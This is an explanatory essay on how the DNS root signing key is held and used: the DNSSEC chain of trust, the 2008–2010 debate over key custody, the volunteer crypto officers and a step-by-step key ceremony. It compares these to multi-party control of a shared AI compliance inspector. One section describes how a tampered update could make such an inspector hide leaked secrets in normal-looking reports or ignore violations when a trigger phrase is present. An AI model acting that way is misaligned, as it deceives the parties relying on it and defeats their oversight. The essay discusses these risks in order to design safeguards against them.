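# DNSSEC root key ceremonies and the IANA stewardship transition as models of multi-party custody

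## The DNS root key, who handles it, and the question about AI inspectors

The domain name system (DNS) is the internet's directory. It turns names people can remember, such as icann.org, into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another, and nearly every email and web page depends on it. At the top of the directory is a short file, the root zone, which lists where to find .com, .org, .uk and every other top-level domain. Since 2010 digital signatures have protected that file, and checking them ultimately depends on a single cryptographic key, the root key.

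A California nonprofit keeps the root key in safes, and its own rules let it use the key only when volunteers from outside the organisation come to help. The United States government oversaw part of the nonprofit's work by contract until 2016, when it gave up the contract. Both cases involve many parties sharing control of something that none of them would happily leave to just one. Rival governments or companies might one day face a similar problem if they let an AI system inspect each other's data centres to check that everyone is keeping to agreed rules, because somebody would have to control that system's software updates.

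### One lookup, from the root down

Suppose somebody types icann.org into a phone's browser. The phone has only a simple DNS program, which passes the query to a more capable server called a recursive resolver. The user's network operator often runs the resolver, though some people use a public one such as Quad9. If the resolver has looked the name up recently, it still has the answer in its cache. If not, it queries a root server, which returns the addresses of the servers for .org. One of the .org servers returns the addresses of the servers for icann.org, and one of the icann.org servers returns the IP address, 192.0.43.7.

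Each body of data along the way is a zone, and each parent zone lists the name servers of its children. Twelve organisations run the root servers. They distribute copies of the root zone but have no part in deciding or editing its contents, according to ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), the main public account of how the root key works.

The engineers who designed the DNS in the 1980s did not make security a priority. A resolver could check only that a reply seemed to come from the address it had queried, and ICANN's plain-language guide *DNSSEC* points out that an attacker can easily fake that address. One forged reply can do lasting damage because the resolver stores it. Anyone who then uses that resolver to look up their bank may land on the attacker's copy of the site and type in a password.

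### Signatures and the trust anchor

DNSSEC, short for Domain Name System Security Extensions, uses public-key signatures to let resolvers detect forged or altered DNS data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, began work on it in the 1990s. The owner of a zone generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The owner then signs the zone's data with the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the data since, but cannot practically use the public key to forge a new signature. Because zone owners sign the data itself rather than each reply, a resolver can check a copy however it arrived.

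The resolver still needs some way to know that a zone's public key is genuine. The parent zone supplies it, by publishing and signing a short fingerprint of the child's key. A resolver that checks signatures, known as a validating resolver, therefore handles icann.org like this:

1. It starts with a copy of the root's public key, already in its configuration.
2. It fetches the root zone's current set of keys and checks that the root key signed the set.
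3. Using a key from that set, it checks the root's signature on the fingerprint for .org, then fetches .org's key and compares the two.
4. It repeats the step one level down, from .org to icann.org.
5. With icann.org's key it checks the signature on the address.

If a signature fails, the resolver discards the answer and the user gets an error. If a zone on the path is unsigned, the chain stops there and the names below it are unprotected.

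The root has no parent, so nothing in the chain authenticates its key. A resolver has to take the copy of the root's public key in step 1, called the trust anchor, as given. The IETF's *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2025) says that trust in an anchor is "assumed and not derived", and that the decision to trust it is made outside the system that relies on it.

A valid DNSSEC signature shows that an answer matches the registry's data, but not that the data is correct. As ICANN warns, it also does not show which company or person is behind a name.

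### Two keys and several organisations

The root zone uses two kinds of key. The root key, or key signing key (KSK), signs only the set of keys in step 2. The zone signing key (ZSK) signs everything else in the root, including the fingerprints for .org and the other top-level domains. Verisign engineer Duane Wessels explains the division in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*. The ZSK is easy to change, and Verisign replaces it every three months. The root key is hard to change because every validating resolver in the world needs the new trust anchor. It has been changed twice, in October 2018 and October 2026.

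In most zones one organisation runs both keys. At the root there are two, and a few more names come up around them:

- ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is the California nonprofit that coordinates domain names.
- IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is no longer a separate body. The name covers a set of registry functions that ICANN is responsible for, including management of the root zone.
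- PTI, or Public Technical Identifiers, is the ICANN affiliate that performs those functions under contract. It operates the root key, using ICANN's buildings, property and staff.
- Verisign is the American company that runs .com. Under a contract with ICANN it also compiles the root zone file, signs it with the ZSK and distributes it to the root server operators.
- NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is the agency of the US Department of Commerce that oversaw the IANA functions by contract until 1 October 2016.

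Resolvers cannot use Verisign's zone-signing key (ZSK) until the root key has signed it, and PTI normally never signs an entry for .com or .org. ICANN also bars anyone with a role in access to one key from having a role in access to the other. But the root key is more powerful. A thief with a working copy of it could sign a ZSK of their own making and use that to sign a false root zone, which resolvers would accept if the thief could get it to them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows operators to use the root key only to sign the root's key set and prove possession of the key, although the key is mathematically able to sign anything.

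### Splitting a key and splitting access to it

PTI keeps the private half of the root key in hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices that store a key and sign data with it without revealing it. The HSMs are at two secure sites, which IANA calls East and West. The key may leave an HSM only in encrypted form, for backup or for transfer between the sites.

An HSM does not prevent misuse by the person who switches it on. To guard against that, designers use a threshold, a rule that any *m* of *n* designated people must take part before something can happen. A threshold of three out of seven keeps one or two dishonest people from acting on their own and lets the work continue when four are ill or unreachable. There are two ways to apply such a rule, and root key custody uses both, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

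One way is to split the key itself, usually with geometry. The person splitting the key marks it as a number on the vertical axis of a graph, draws a straight line through it at a random slope, and gives each holder one point on the line. Any two holders can redraw the line and read off the key. A single holder learns nothing, since a line through one point can cross the axis anywhere. A more complicated curve can require more points, such as five.

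The other way is to keep the key whole inside a device and split access to the device. Each holder has something that helps unlock the device, but no part of the key itself.

The holders at the root are the trusted community representatives, who are volunteers from the DNS technical community. Fourteen of them are crypto officers, seven for each site. Each crypto officer has a physical key to a safe deposit box inside the secure site, and the box contains a smart card. Three of the seven cards activate an HSM that already holds the whole root key. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the protection comes from the boxes and the people who have to attend.

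Seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, each hold a share of a separate key that encrypts the root key's backups. Any five of them can reconstruct that key, but even all seven could not sign anything without access to PTI's safes, where the encrypted backups are kept.

The two methods fail differently. Once holders combine their shares, the complete secret exists somewhere, and whoever has it can use it without them. Crypto officers have to consent every time, but they depend on the device, the safe and the building, and the organisation they are there to check controls all three. They can refuse to help, but they cannot take the key away, and an intruder who could break open an HSM would not need them.

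IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current volunteers from 17 countries. Three are American, and one share holder, Jiankang Yao, is from China and has served since 2010. People directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign are ineligible. Volunteers apply by sending a statement of interest to IANA, and they do not represent their governments. IANA says their role is meant to improve "confidence and acceptance" of DNSSEC among the wider internet community.

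### Custody, content authority and reliance

Control of the DNS involves three powers, which in practice belong to different people, so holding the root key does not give anyone full control.

*Custody* means having what is needed to sign. Under the normal procedure, PTI can activate the HSM only when at least three crypto officers at one site bring their keys.

*Content authority* is the power to decide what gets signed. For example, only the manager of .org may ask to withdraw the fingerprint of .org's key from the root zone. PTI authenticates and checks the request, then Verisign makes the change and signs the new file. Crypto officers have no say at any stage and no reason to know about the request.

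*Reliance* means deciding whose signature to accept, and that decision belongs to whoever runs a resolver. The operator can turn validation on or off by changing a few lines in a configuration file. IANA can publish a new root key, but it cannot install the key on other operators' resolvers. In practice, operators often don't use this power, because many resolvers update automatically. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes how these resolvers accept a new key after observing it in the root zone for a set period under the old key's signature. An operator who leaves automatic updates on lets IANA choose the key, but can take back that choice by turning them off.

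### An AI inspector that rivals would share

A shared AI inspector would be an AI system that several parties give access to their facilities or data so it can check compliance with agreed rules, and that reports only violations. The idea comes from work on how states could verify an agreement about AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the familiar arms control problem that a state may refuse to limit itself if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Checking requires someone to examine the models, code and data that a rival would most like to steal.

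Nuclear inspectors have met the same suspicion for decades. A historian cited in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) writes that states still fear industrial espionage by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, even though the agency reported no substantiated leak of the information it handles. Human inspectors cannot forget what they have seen, so software might be easier to accept if it ran inside the inspected party's building, released one short verdict and kept nothing else.

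The most detailed design so far is in Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Devices in the inspected data centre record its network traffic and send the inspecting party only hashes, fingerprints that commit the owner to the data without disclosing it. The inspecting party later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a sealed room of computers on its own premises, where "inspector agents" look for forbidden uses. Each party trusts different computers in the room, and these must agree on the result before anything leaves it. The output may be only the list of hashes checked, but it can also identify suspicious ones if the agents find any.

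No such system is in operation, though parts of it have been demonstrated. Cankaya mentions a demonstration that uses the AI model Claude to determine whether a machine is training a model or running one, based on measurements such as power use and memory activity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought a mutually trusted AI system would be very useful for checking complex properties, but only given "favorable developments in AI technology". They expected most of the verification methods they surveyed to need years of research first.

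An AI inspector would need updates because rules change and evaders learn. Cankaya wants the screening software to be replaceable so that a newer version can recheck old records and catch tricks that an earlier one missed. But this gives great power to whoever supplies the software. An update could make the inspector leak secrets, either by widening what it reports or by hiding stolen information in reports that look normal. Cankaya considers even a leak of a few bits potentially serious when the machine works on a rival's model weights. An update could also make the inspector miss violations, for instance by training it to pass any workload that contains a certain phrase. If the inspector reports only violations, a lack of reports could mean either that everyone is complying or that someone has tampered with it.

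An obvious precaution is to run an update only after every party has signed it. Cankaya lists checking for two such signatures among the jobs simple enough for minimal, well-secured hardware. The parties who must sign, called approvers here, would face the same questions that the DNS has had to settle for its root: who holds the signing keys, who decides what goes into an update, and whether a party that distrusts the result can refuse to install it.

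## The choice of a single key operator, 2008 to 2010

In 2008, much as today, ICANN checked requested changes to the root zone and Verisign made them, but NTIA had to approve each change first. DNSSEC also required someone to look after the root key, and people disagreed sharply about who that should be. Verisign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) describes whoever controls the key as, technically, "the final authority over what information is published in the root zone".

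### A plan for several root keys

*Securing The Root* (Kuerbis and Mueller, 2007) was an early proposal to have more than one root key. It was meant to reduce the US government's control over the root without handing that control to a committee of governments. Brenden Kuerbis and Milton Mueller belonged to the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study internet policy.

Under their plan, which the Internet Governance Project also summarised online, a small number of non-governmental "root key operators" would each generate their own root key and ZSK. Each would sign the combined set of public keys and its own copy of the root zone. Verisign would merge the copies and publish the result. A resolver could start from any of the root keys, so an outage at one operator need not affect resolvers that also trusted another. NTIA would no longer approve changes.

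One operator's signature was enough for any resolver that relied on that operator, so this was not a threshold scheme. A dishonest operator could alter its copy of the file and send those resolvers to false addresses. The Internet Governance Project proposed to remedy this by comparing the copies before publication, which is easy with such a small file.

But one reader replied that an operator would then have "little choice but to blindly sign" whatever Verisign sent. Thierry Moreau, a cryptography consultant, suggested publishing the disagreements so that anyone could see which operator had refused to endorse a country's entry. Allowing operators to disagree can leave users with conflicting roots, but unless they can, the extra signatures add little beyond a check for copying errors.

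### The bids from ICANN and Verisign

On 2 September 2008, ICANN proposed to the Department of Commerce that it take over editing the root zone, hold both keys and sign the file, leaving Verisign only to distribute it. Verisign replied on 22 September with a plan to remain the editor and also hold the ZSK. It proposed sharing control of the root key among the twelve organisations that run the root servers, any five of which could authorise its use.

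Verisign would keep the root key in an HSM at its site in Mountain View, California. Each root server operator would get a green plastic key containing an identifying chip and choose a PIN. The HSM would sign once five operators had plugged in their plastic keys and typed their PINs. The plastic keys would contain no part of the root key, so the plan split access to the HSM, not the root key itself. The operators would meet once a year to sign twelve sets of keys in advance, one for each month, and Verisign would store them until it needed them.

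Verisign argued that the operators were neutral and technically competent, and that storing the key for them would give Verisign no special control. The Internet Governance Project welcomed the use of a threshold but thought five was far too low. It counted the thirteen root servers instead of their twelve operators (Verisign runs two servers), and found that ten were legally based in the United States and that the US government had substantial influence over six. It wanted a threshold above six, and preferably above ten.

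The arithmetic supports the complaint. Blocking a signature under an *m* of *n* rule takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals, which for five of twelve is eight. By Verisign's count, only three of the operators were based outside the United States, so they could not have blocked a signature by themselves, and the American operators could have signed without them. A threshold of ten would have given the three foreign operators a joint veto, but the absence of any three operators would also have stopped the signing. And since Verisign would already hold up to a year's signatures, a refusal might have had no effect for months.

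### NTIA's six options

By the autumn of 2008, signing the root had become somewhat urgent. Sweden, Brazil and a few others had signed their top-level domains, but because the root was unsigned, resolver operators had to collect and maintain each domain's key separately. A new way of forging DNS replies had also become public in July. NTIA opened an inquiry on 9 October and gave the public until 24 November to comment. CircleID (2008) carried a report that NTIA had earlier prevented ICANN from holding its own consultation.

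NTIA's *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2008) set out six possible "process flows":

| Flow | Holder of the root key | Who generates the ZSK | Who signs the root zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new third party | Verisign | Verisign |
| 2 | A new third party | The third party | Verisign |
| 3 | A new third party | The third party | The third party |
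| 4 (close to ICANN's bid) | ICANN | ICANN | ICANN |
| 5 (close to Verisign's bid) | Verisign | Verisign | Verisign |
| 6 ("M of N") | Several organisations, each with a share | Verisign | Verisign |

NTIA kept its power of approval in all six. Anyone who objected to that power had to argue against the terms of the inquiry.

Under the M of N design, *N* organisations would help generate the root key and each keep a share, and any *M* of them, such as three of five, could sign. NTIA applied the rule only to the root key because the ZSK is in use every day. It warned that each extra participant would make key management more complicated. It proposed no values for *M* or *N* and left open what kind of organisation should qualify.

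NTIA also left open whether the whole key would ever exist in one place. Its diagram, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, shows the holders using their shares to "reconstitute" the key, which would put the complete secret inside some machine at every signing. But the notice also cites research on signing without reassembling the key. The root key uses RSA, a common signature method in which the signer turns the data into a number *h* and raises it to a secret power *d*, keeping the remainder after division by a public number. Since *h*^*a* × *h*^*b* = *h*^(*a*+*b*), several people can hold numbers that add up to *d*. Each raises *h* to their own number, and multiplying the results gives the ordinary signature without anyone assembling *d*. In this simple form every holder has to take part, and letting any three of five sign requires a more complex method. NTIA asked whether the technique would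 need extra testing before it was used.

### What respondents said about American control

About fifty responses came in, including several from foreign registries and network groups. Patrik Fältström, a Swedish engineer, had already argued in *NTIA and RIPE* (2008) that running the root affects everyone, not only people in the United States. In *Comments regarding the signing of the DNSSEC root*, Blokzijl (2008) sent NTIA 13 principles on behalf of RIPE, a forum of network operators that began in Europe. Three of these were that the world must accept root signing as "a global initiative", that DNSSEC was "not about control", and that there was no technical reason to create a new organisation to oversee the signing.

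Nominet, which runs .uk, did not want signing the root to strengthen or weaken the US government's role. It thought governments should settle the question of that role separately, through the talks that followed the UN's 2005 internet summit in Tunis. It supported ICANN's plan because it thought extra operators would add complexity "without improving oversight", and it was uneasy about giving Verisign, the largest operator of top-level domains, a central position in the signing.

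*Comments on Docket Number 0810021307-81308-1*, from the Swedish Post and Telecom Agency and the .SE registry, made the strongest case against M of N. They said a group of trusted third parties could share access to the root key if the community wanted that, but they saw no need, because ICANN already decided what went into the root zone and would continue to do so. They also objected that Verisign's plan would make Verisign hard to replace, even though the root server operators would authorise each use of the key.

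Another Swedish organisation, the root server operator Autonomica, liked the idea better. Its *Response to the NTIA Notice of Inquiry* (2008) says M of N could relieve "some of the political anxiety" around the root. But Autonomica put speed first and suggested starting with a simple arrangement that could change later. It insisted that the root key be replaceable, because otherwise people would always suspect a former holder of keeping a copy, and the first organisation to hold the key would stay in the role indefinitely.

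Many engineers were just as impatient. Paul Hoffman, who drafted a response with six colleagues, wrote in *Proposal for Signing the DNSSEC Root* on CircleID that they would accept either party already trusted to put information into the root.

### The volunteers

By early 2010, ICANN, Verisign and the Department of Commerce were building an arrangement that resembled flow 1, with ICANN in the third party's role. ICANN would operate the root key, Verisign would operate the ZSK, and NTIA would still authorise changes. The DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* quotes ICANN describing itself as providing the root key service "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce".

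That gave two American organisations the keys and left the American government with the final approval. ICANN answered the obvious complaint by inviting outsiders into the process. It published a proposal for trusted community representatives in April 2010, and its chief operating officer, Doug Brent, wrote to ICANN's advisory groups on behalf of IANA asking for help finding 21 of them. The scheme was a trial. ICANN would choose the volunteers for their knowledge and, as far as possible, their geographic spread. They would have to be able to travel to the United States, up to four times a year for the crypto officers.

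IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) barred anyone affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or the Department of Commerce. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) explains that the volunteers paid their own costs to keep them independent of ICANN. It also notes that the original proposal set no limit on how long they could serve.

Burkov's *DNS root key management* gives figures that add up to 61 applicants. ICANN chose 21 people from 18 countries, including four Americans. Two of the seven crypto officers for the eastern site were American, as was one of the seven for the western site. Activating an HSM took three officers, so neither site could hold a ceremony with Americans alone. Verisign's five-of-twelve rule would have allowed an all-American ceremony.

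The 21 volunteers were still a fairly narrow group. At least five, including the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, had signed responses to NTIA's inquiry. The Internet Governance Project had predicted "the usual suspects" from the technical community, and asked why network operators in countries such as China and Russia would bother "participating in the theater", though ICANN did choose a Chinese and a Russian volunteer.

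Dmitry Burkov, the Russian, wrote, "We are not Key holders or keepers." He saw crypto officers mainly as supervisors or witnesses. He doubted that the recovery key share holders were necessary at all, since the crypto officers could generate a new key from scratch after a catastrophe, and he called the share holders' role more psychological or political.

### The odds of a conspiracy

Ólafur Guðmundsson, one of the reserve crypto officers, wrote that conspirators had less than a one in a million chance of compromising the root key if 5% of people were dishonest (quoted in Internet Society, 2015). He said the designers had formally included this figure in the specification.

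The crypto officers alone cannot provide that much protection. If each of the seven at a site has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 1 in 270. To bring the risk below one in a million, a plot must also require about three other people, such as the staff who control the doors and safes. If each of them also has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the risk falls to roughly 1 in 2 million. In his notes in *DNSSEC Root Signing HowTo, Lessons Learned, and Future Impact* (2010), ICANN's Richard Lamb recommended this kind of layering, combining door controls, safes and a threshold to reduce the probability of collusion. On how much risk of internal collusion to accept, he wrote "pick a number: 1 in a million?", which sounds more like a target than a measurement.

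The calculation also assumes that people turn dishonest independently. Staff of the same company can all receive the same instruction from a manager or a court, and then requiring three insiders gives little more protection than requiring one. A key split among organisations in different countries would have been much stronger against such instructions, provided the threshold was higher than the number of holders in any one country. An order to ICANN, or a break-in at its buildings, would not have been enough to produce a signature. Replacing ICANN might also have been easier, since the other holders would still have had their shares.

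But each organisation would have needed secure premises and trained staff, which Verisign said the root server operators lacked. They would have had to agree on who could join, replace members who left, and test a technique that nobody had used at the root. Their control would also have been crude, because the root key signs only the set of keys. They could not have rejected a single disputed entry, such as one for a country's domain. They could only have refused to sign any keys, and once the existing signatures ran out, validating resolvers everywhere would have started rejecting answers.

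Crypto officers have the same clumsy veto, without the expense of several secure sites. A contributor to NANOG's *Web expert on his 'catastrophe' key for the internet*, a discussion on a network operators' mailing list, said the only real requirement was that ICANN could not sign anything without the volunteer officers. That was a reasonable standard for people who mainly feared secret misuse by ICANN's staff, but it offered much less protection against pressure on ICANN itself, because ICANN chose the volunteers and owned the safes. Autonomica had hoped a simple start would leave room for more elaborate arrangements later, but the root key still has a single operator.

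### The first ceremonies

The engineers also worried that larger, signed replies might not reach some users, so they first published what Lamb calls a "deliberately unvalidatable root zone". It contained real signatures but dummy keys, and the key text included a warning not to use them. No resolver could depend on the signatures, so the engineers could have removed them without breaking anything. They found no problems.

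The first ceremony took place on 16 June 2010 in Culpeper, Virginia. Price, writing for the .org registry, counted 14 volunteers, and ICANN (2010) said they came from more than ten countries. Three cameras recorded the participants as they followed a detailed checklist, generated the root key and signed Verisign's keys for July to September. Burkov was a little surprised that they generated the key and signed with it at the same ceremony. On 12 July, a second ceremony in El Segundo, California, copied the root key to the backup site and signed Verisign's keys for October to December. The real keys replaced the dummy keys in the root zone on 15 July, and resolvers could start checking the zone's signatures.

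## A routine key signing ceremony, step by step

PTI held its sixty-third root key ceremony on Thursday 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, where the first one took place sixteen years earlier. Its one stated purpose was to sign Verisign's zone signing key for the first three months of 2027. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), the ceremony began at 1 p.m., after check-in and lunch. PTI allowed four and a half hours for it and kept the following day in reserve. The signing was quick. The HSM's log is timestamped 1:51 p.m., and the four signing logs are timestamped between 2:25 and 2:39. Participants spend most of the afternoon taking equipment out of safes, checking that nobody has touched it since the last ceremony, and putting it back.

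Some ceremonies include other tasks. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records that staff also destroyed two HSMs at the previous ceremony, in El Segundo on 12 August. According to Ondřej Filip, a Czech crypto officer, a ceremony in May 2022 also included reissuing the officers' cards. It took 14 people six hours.

### Who attends and what they hold

Under IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, at least 13 people must attend, eight of them staff. A ceremony administrator runs the event and performs most of the steps. An internal witness follows the script and records any departure from it. Each has a deputy, partly because nobody may be alone in the inner rooms. The other staff are two safe controllers, a system administrator and someone from the team that plans the ceremonies. The five outsiders are three crypto officers, an auditor and a representative of Verisign. Members of the public and journalists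 can also volunteer as witnesses.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides up the keys, safe combinations and door access as follows:

| Role | Number | What they hold | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 per site | A guard key, which every deposit box needs in addition to its own key | Staff |
| Internal witness | At least 2 per site | Door access to the inner rooms, which works only alongside an administrator | Staff |
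| Equipment safe controller | 2 per site | The combination of the safe containing the HSMs | Staff |
| Credentials safe controller | 2 per site | The combination of the safe containing the deposit boxes | Staff |
| Crypto officer | 7 per site, 3 needed | The key to one deposit box | Volunteers |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 in all, 5 needed | One share of the key that encrypts the backups | Volunteers |

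Nobody may know the combinations of both safes, and no crypto officer may serve at both sites.

Crypto officers take home only the key to the box that holds their card, and a thief who stole that key would still have to get into the building to reach the card. Recovery key share holders take their secret shares away on smart cards, which they keep in bank deposit boxes or similar places near home. Once a year they have to prove that they still have them. They play no part in a routine ceremony.

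The volunteers have no contract with PTI that obliges them to attend. PTI therefore cannot compel them to help with something they object to, but it also has to rely on their goodwill for four ceremonies a year.

IANA chooses the volunteers from those who apply. In *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root*, Martinez Cagnazzo (2025) describes his own application. He was moderating a few mailing lists in 2010 when he saw the call for applicants, and he did not fully understand what the job involved. He had to fill in a form and find three well-known people in the field to vouch for him, which he found hard. One was the chief executive of LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, where Martinez Cagnazzo later worked. He stepped down as a volunteer in May 2025 to make room for others, after noticing that only three of the original volunteers were left.

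Seventeen countries is a good spread for a group of 21, but references from established figures favour people whom the registries and network operators already know. Someone who distrusts ICANN may care more about those connections than about the members' nationalities.

### Into the safe room

Both sites are in data centres run by Equinix. ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report*, an audit report for the year to November 2023, describes seven tiers of physical security. Equinix controls the outer two, and ICANN controls the rest, with two-factor door locks, video and motion alarms. Tier 4 is the ceremony room. Tier 5 is the safe room, a cage that can be entered only from the ceremony room. The two safes are tier 6, and the HSMs and deposit boxes inside them are tier 7.

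Crypto officers have no right of entry to any tier, so staff escort them throughout. The equipment comes out in roughly this order:

1. The ceremony administrator and the internal witness enter the ceremony room together, since neither can do so alone, and bring in the others.
2. They escort a safe controller into the cage to open the credentials safe. The administrator and each crypto officer then use their two keys to open that officer's box, and the officer takes out a card in a sealed, tamper-evident bag.
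3. A different controller opens the equipment safe. Out come an HSM, a laptop and the laptop's operating system disc, also in sealed bags.
4. Back in the ceremony room, the participants check the numbers on the bags against earlier records. They also check that the laptop has no hard drive and no battery, so that it cannot carry anything over from one ceremony to the next.
5. The administrator starts the laptop from the disc and connects it to the HSM.
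6. Three officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time, and the HSM becomes active. At least three officers have to stay for as long as it remains so, under IANA's policy.

The disc needs more scrutiny than any other item on the table, because an active HSM signs data that the laptop sends it, and a doctored program on the disc could send it something other than Verisign's keys to sign. ICANN's main protections are an independent review of the code and publication of the disc's contents, which anyone can download and check against the announced hash. Neither the laptop nor the HSM connects to an outside network.

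### Thirty-two words

A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a key signing request, a file containing the sets of public keys for the root key to sign. PTI's staff calculate the file's hash and confirm it with Verisign by telephone or another separate channel. At the ceremony, the file is transferred to the laptop on a USB stick.

The signing program first checks automatically that each set of keys in the request is signed with the active ZSK, which proves that the requester holds the private half of that key. It also checks for a cryptographic link to the previous quarter's request. If it finds none, staff must confirm the file with a known source before they can override the check.

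Then it displays the file's hash, which is 64 characters long and hard to read aloud, so the program also converts it into 32 words from a standard list. The words for the last quarter of 2022 began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur", according to Wessels's account in CircleID. Verisign's representative shows identification and proof of employment, then reads out the words for the file Verisign sent, as everyone else compares them with those on the screen. If they match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

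A match means the file on the stick is the one Verisign sent, because changing even one character would produce a completely different string of words. The comparison doesn't protect against a doctored signing program, which could display the right words and sign something else.

IANA's procedure also allows PTI to skip the reading if the program can trace the request to the previous one. For a genuine request, the reading therefore mostly repeats what the program has already checked. It would matter more if someone had stolen Verisign's current ZSK and used it to make a request that passed the automatic checks.

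### What comes out of the room

The program produces a signed key response, which contains the root key's signature on each set of keys. A member of PTI's planning team takes it away on a USB stick, and IANA usually sends it to Verisign the next day. Verisign runs its own checks before loading the signatures into the system that publishes the root zone.

The program ran four times at ceremony 63 because PTI had replaced the root key the month before and wanted alternatives ready. One run continued the changeover, one kept it at the same stage, and two prepared for backing out of it. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC (2025) said similar precautions at the April 2025 ceremony were meant for emergencies, such as having to withdraw the new key.

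When the signing is over, the administrator switches off the HSM. Nobody leaves until the equipment and cards are back in the safes in sealed and signed bags. IANA then publishes almost everything. For ceremony 63, it posted the planned script, the copy annotated on the day, footage from three cameras, the laptop and HSM logs, and the operating system. It also broadcast the ceremony live and keeps a recording.

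### Ten-day slots and 21-day signatures

PTI divides the quarter into nine slots of ten days, stretching the last one if necessary, and gives Verisign a separately signed set of keys for each. Every signature is valid for 21 days. In the last quarter of 2022, for example, the signature for the first slot ran from 1 to 22 October and the next from 11 October to 1 November. If Verisign was late in switching to the second signature, it had eleven days before the first expired. The key sets for the first and last slots of each quarter contain two ZSKs instead of one, so that resolvers can fetch the new key before Verisign retires the old one.

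The lifetimes are short because nobody can withdraw a signature once it is issued. If a thief stole the ZSK, resolvers would accept it for as long as the thief could show them a key set that included it and carried an unexpired signature from the root key. With 21-day signatures, an old key set soon becomes useless. Sets signed for later in the quarter would be more useful to the thief, and ICANN lists signatures on future key sets among the records it must keep confidential.

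If the signatures expired without replacements, validating resolvers would have no key they could trust for checking the root zone. Unsigned names would fail as well as signed ones, because a resolver accepts an unsigned domain only if the zone above it supplies signed proof that the domain has no key, and the resolver could no longer check that proof. As cached answers expired, people using validating resolvers, but not others, would lose access to websites and email until the resolvers' operators switched validation off.

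IANA's procedure allows plenty of time to prevent this. PTI must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the start of the quarter it covers, and ceremony 63 took place 50 days before. On the standard schedule, the August signatures expire on 10 January 2027, so a complete failure in November would have left 59 days to try again. The November signatures last until 12 April.

The slack also weakens the crypto officers' veto. If all seven officers at Culpeper had refused to come, the refusal would have had no effect on internet users for more than eight weeks, and PTI could have spent that time trying the other site or its emergency procedures. Officers also cannot withdraw the signatures after a ceremony has finished.

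### Three of seven and five of seven

Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off between having too few people turn up and having too many turn out to be crooks. Suppose each of seven holders has the same chance *p* of attending, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* attend is

C(7, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(7 − *k*),

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from seven. If *p* is 0.8, the chances of nobody, one person or two people attending are about 0.00001, 0.0004 and 0.0043. They add up to 0.0047, so at least three people attend 99.5% of the time. The same formula gives the chance of corruption if *p* is instead the probability that a holder is corrupt, here 0.05.

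| Threshold out of 7 | Chance that enough attend | Chance that enough are corrupt | Refusals that would block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 30% | 7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 5 | 85% | 6 in a million | 3 |
| 7 | 21% | Under 1 in a billion | 1 |

A threshold of three of seven suits a quarterly ceremony, while five of seven suits the recovery shares because PTI hopes never to need them and they would do more harm in the wrong hands. An 85% chance of getting enough people to attend would be too low for a quarterly ceremony. It is easier to accept in a rare emergency, when the organisers can urge people to come and, if too few do, try again the following week.

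The 80% and 5% are only illustrations. In practice PTI arranges attendance in advance and tries to have at least four crypto officers at every ceremony, so that the ceremony can go ahead if one drops out. Four came in April 2025. The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because closed borders or cancelled flights could keep most of the officers at home at once, which would make the 99.5% nearly meaningless.

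The 0.4% chance of three corrupt officers is less alarming because three officers cannot sign by themselves. They would need the administrator and an internal witness to let them in to where the safes are. They would then need the administrator's guard key and the combination of the credentials safe to reach their cards, and the combination of the other safe, which a different person holds, to reach the HSM. Under the normal rules, they would have to recruit at least four members of staff.

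Four corrupt staff members, however, could get much further without any officers. They could enter the room and open both safes, leaving only the locks on the deposit boxes between them and the cards. Those locks can be forced, and IANA has a procedure for doing so when an officer's key is unavailable. If staff did this secretly, the officer would find a broken lock and a torn bag at the next ceremony. ICANN runs the cameras and alarms inside the site, so the officer's own inspection of the box is one of the few checks that do not depend on ICANN's staff. The box keys are therefore better at exposing theft by insiders than at preventing it.

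### What witnesses and auditors can check

Anyone in the room or watching from home can check that the staff followed the script and explained any departures from it. They can also compare the hash of the operating system with the published one, and hear whether the words read out by Verisign's representative match those on the screen. They cannot see inside the HSM, so they have to rely on its manufacturer and the laboratories that certified it. They also cannot tell whether somebody has threatened the participants.

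The witnesses don't decide what the root zone contains. The file at the ceremony contains keys and dates, but no entries for .com or any country's domain. If PTI and Verisign wrongly removed a country's domain from the root zone the next morning, Verisign could sign the altered zone with its ZSK, and the signatures the crypto officers helped make at the ceremony would still authenticate that ZSK.

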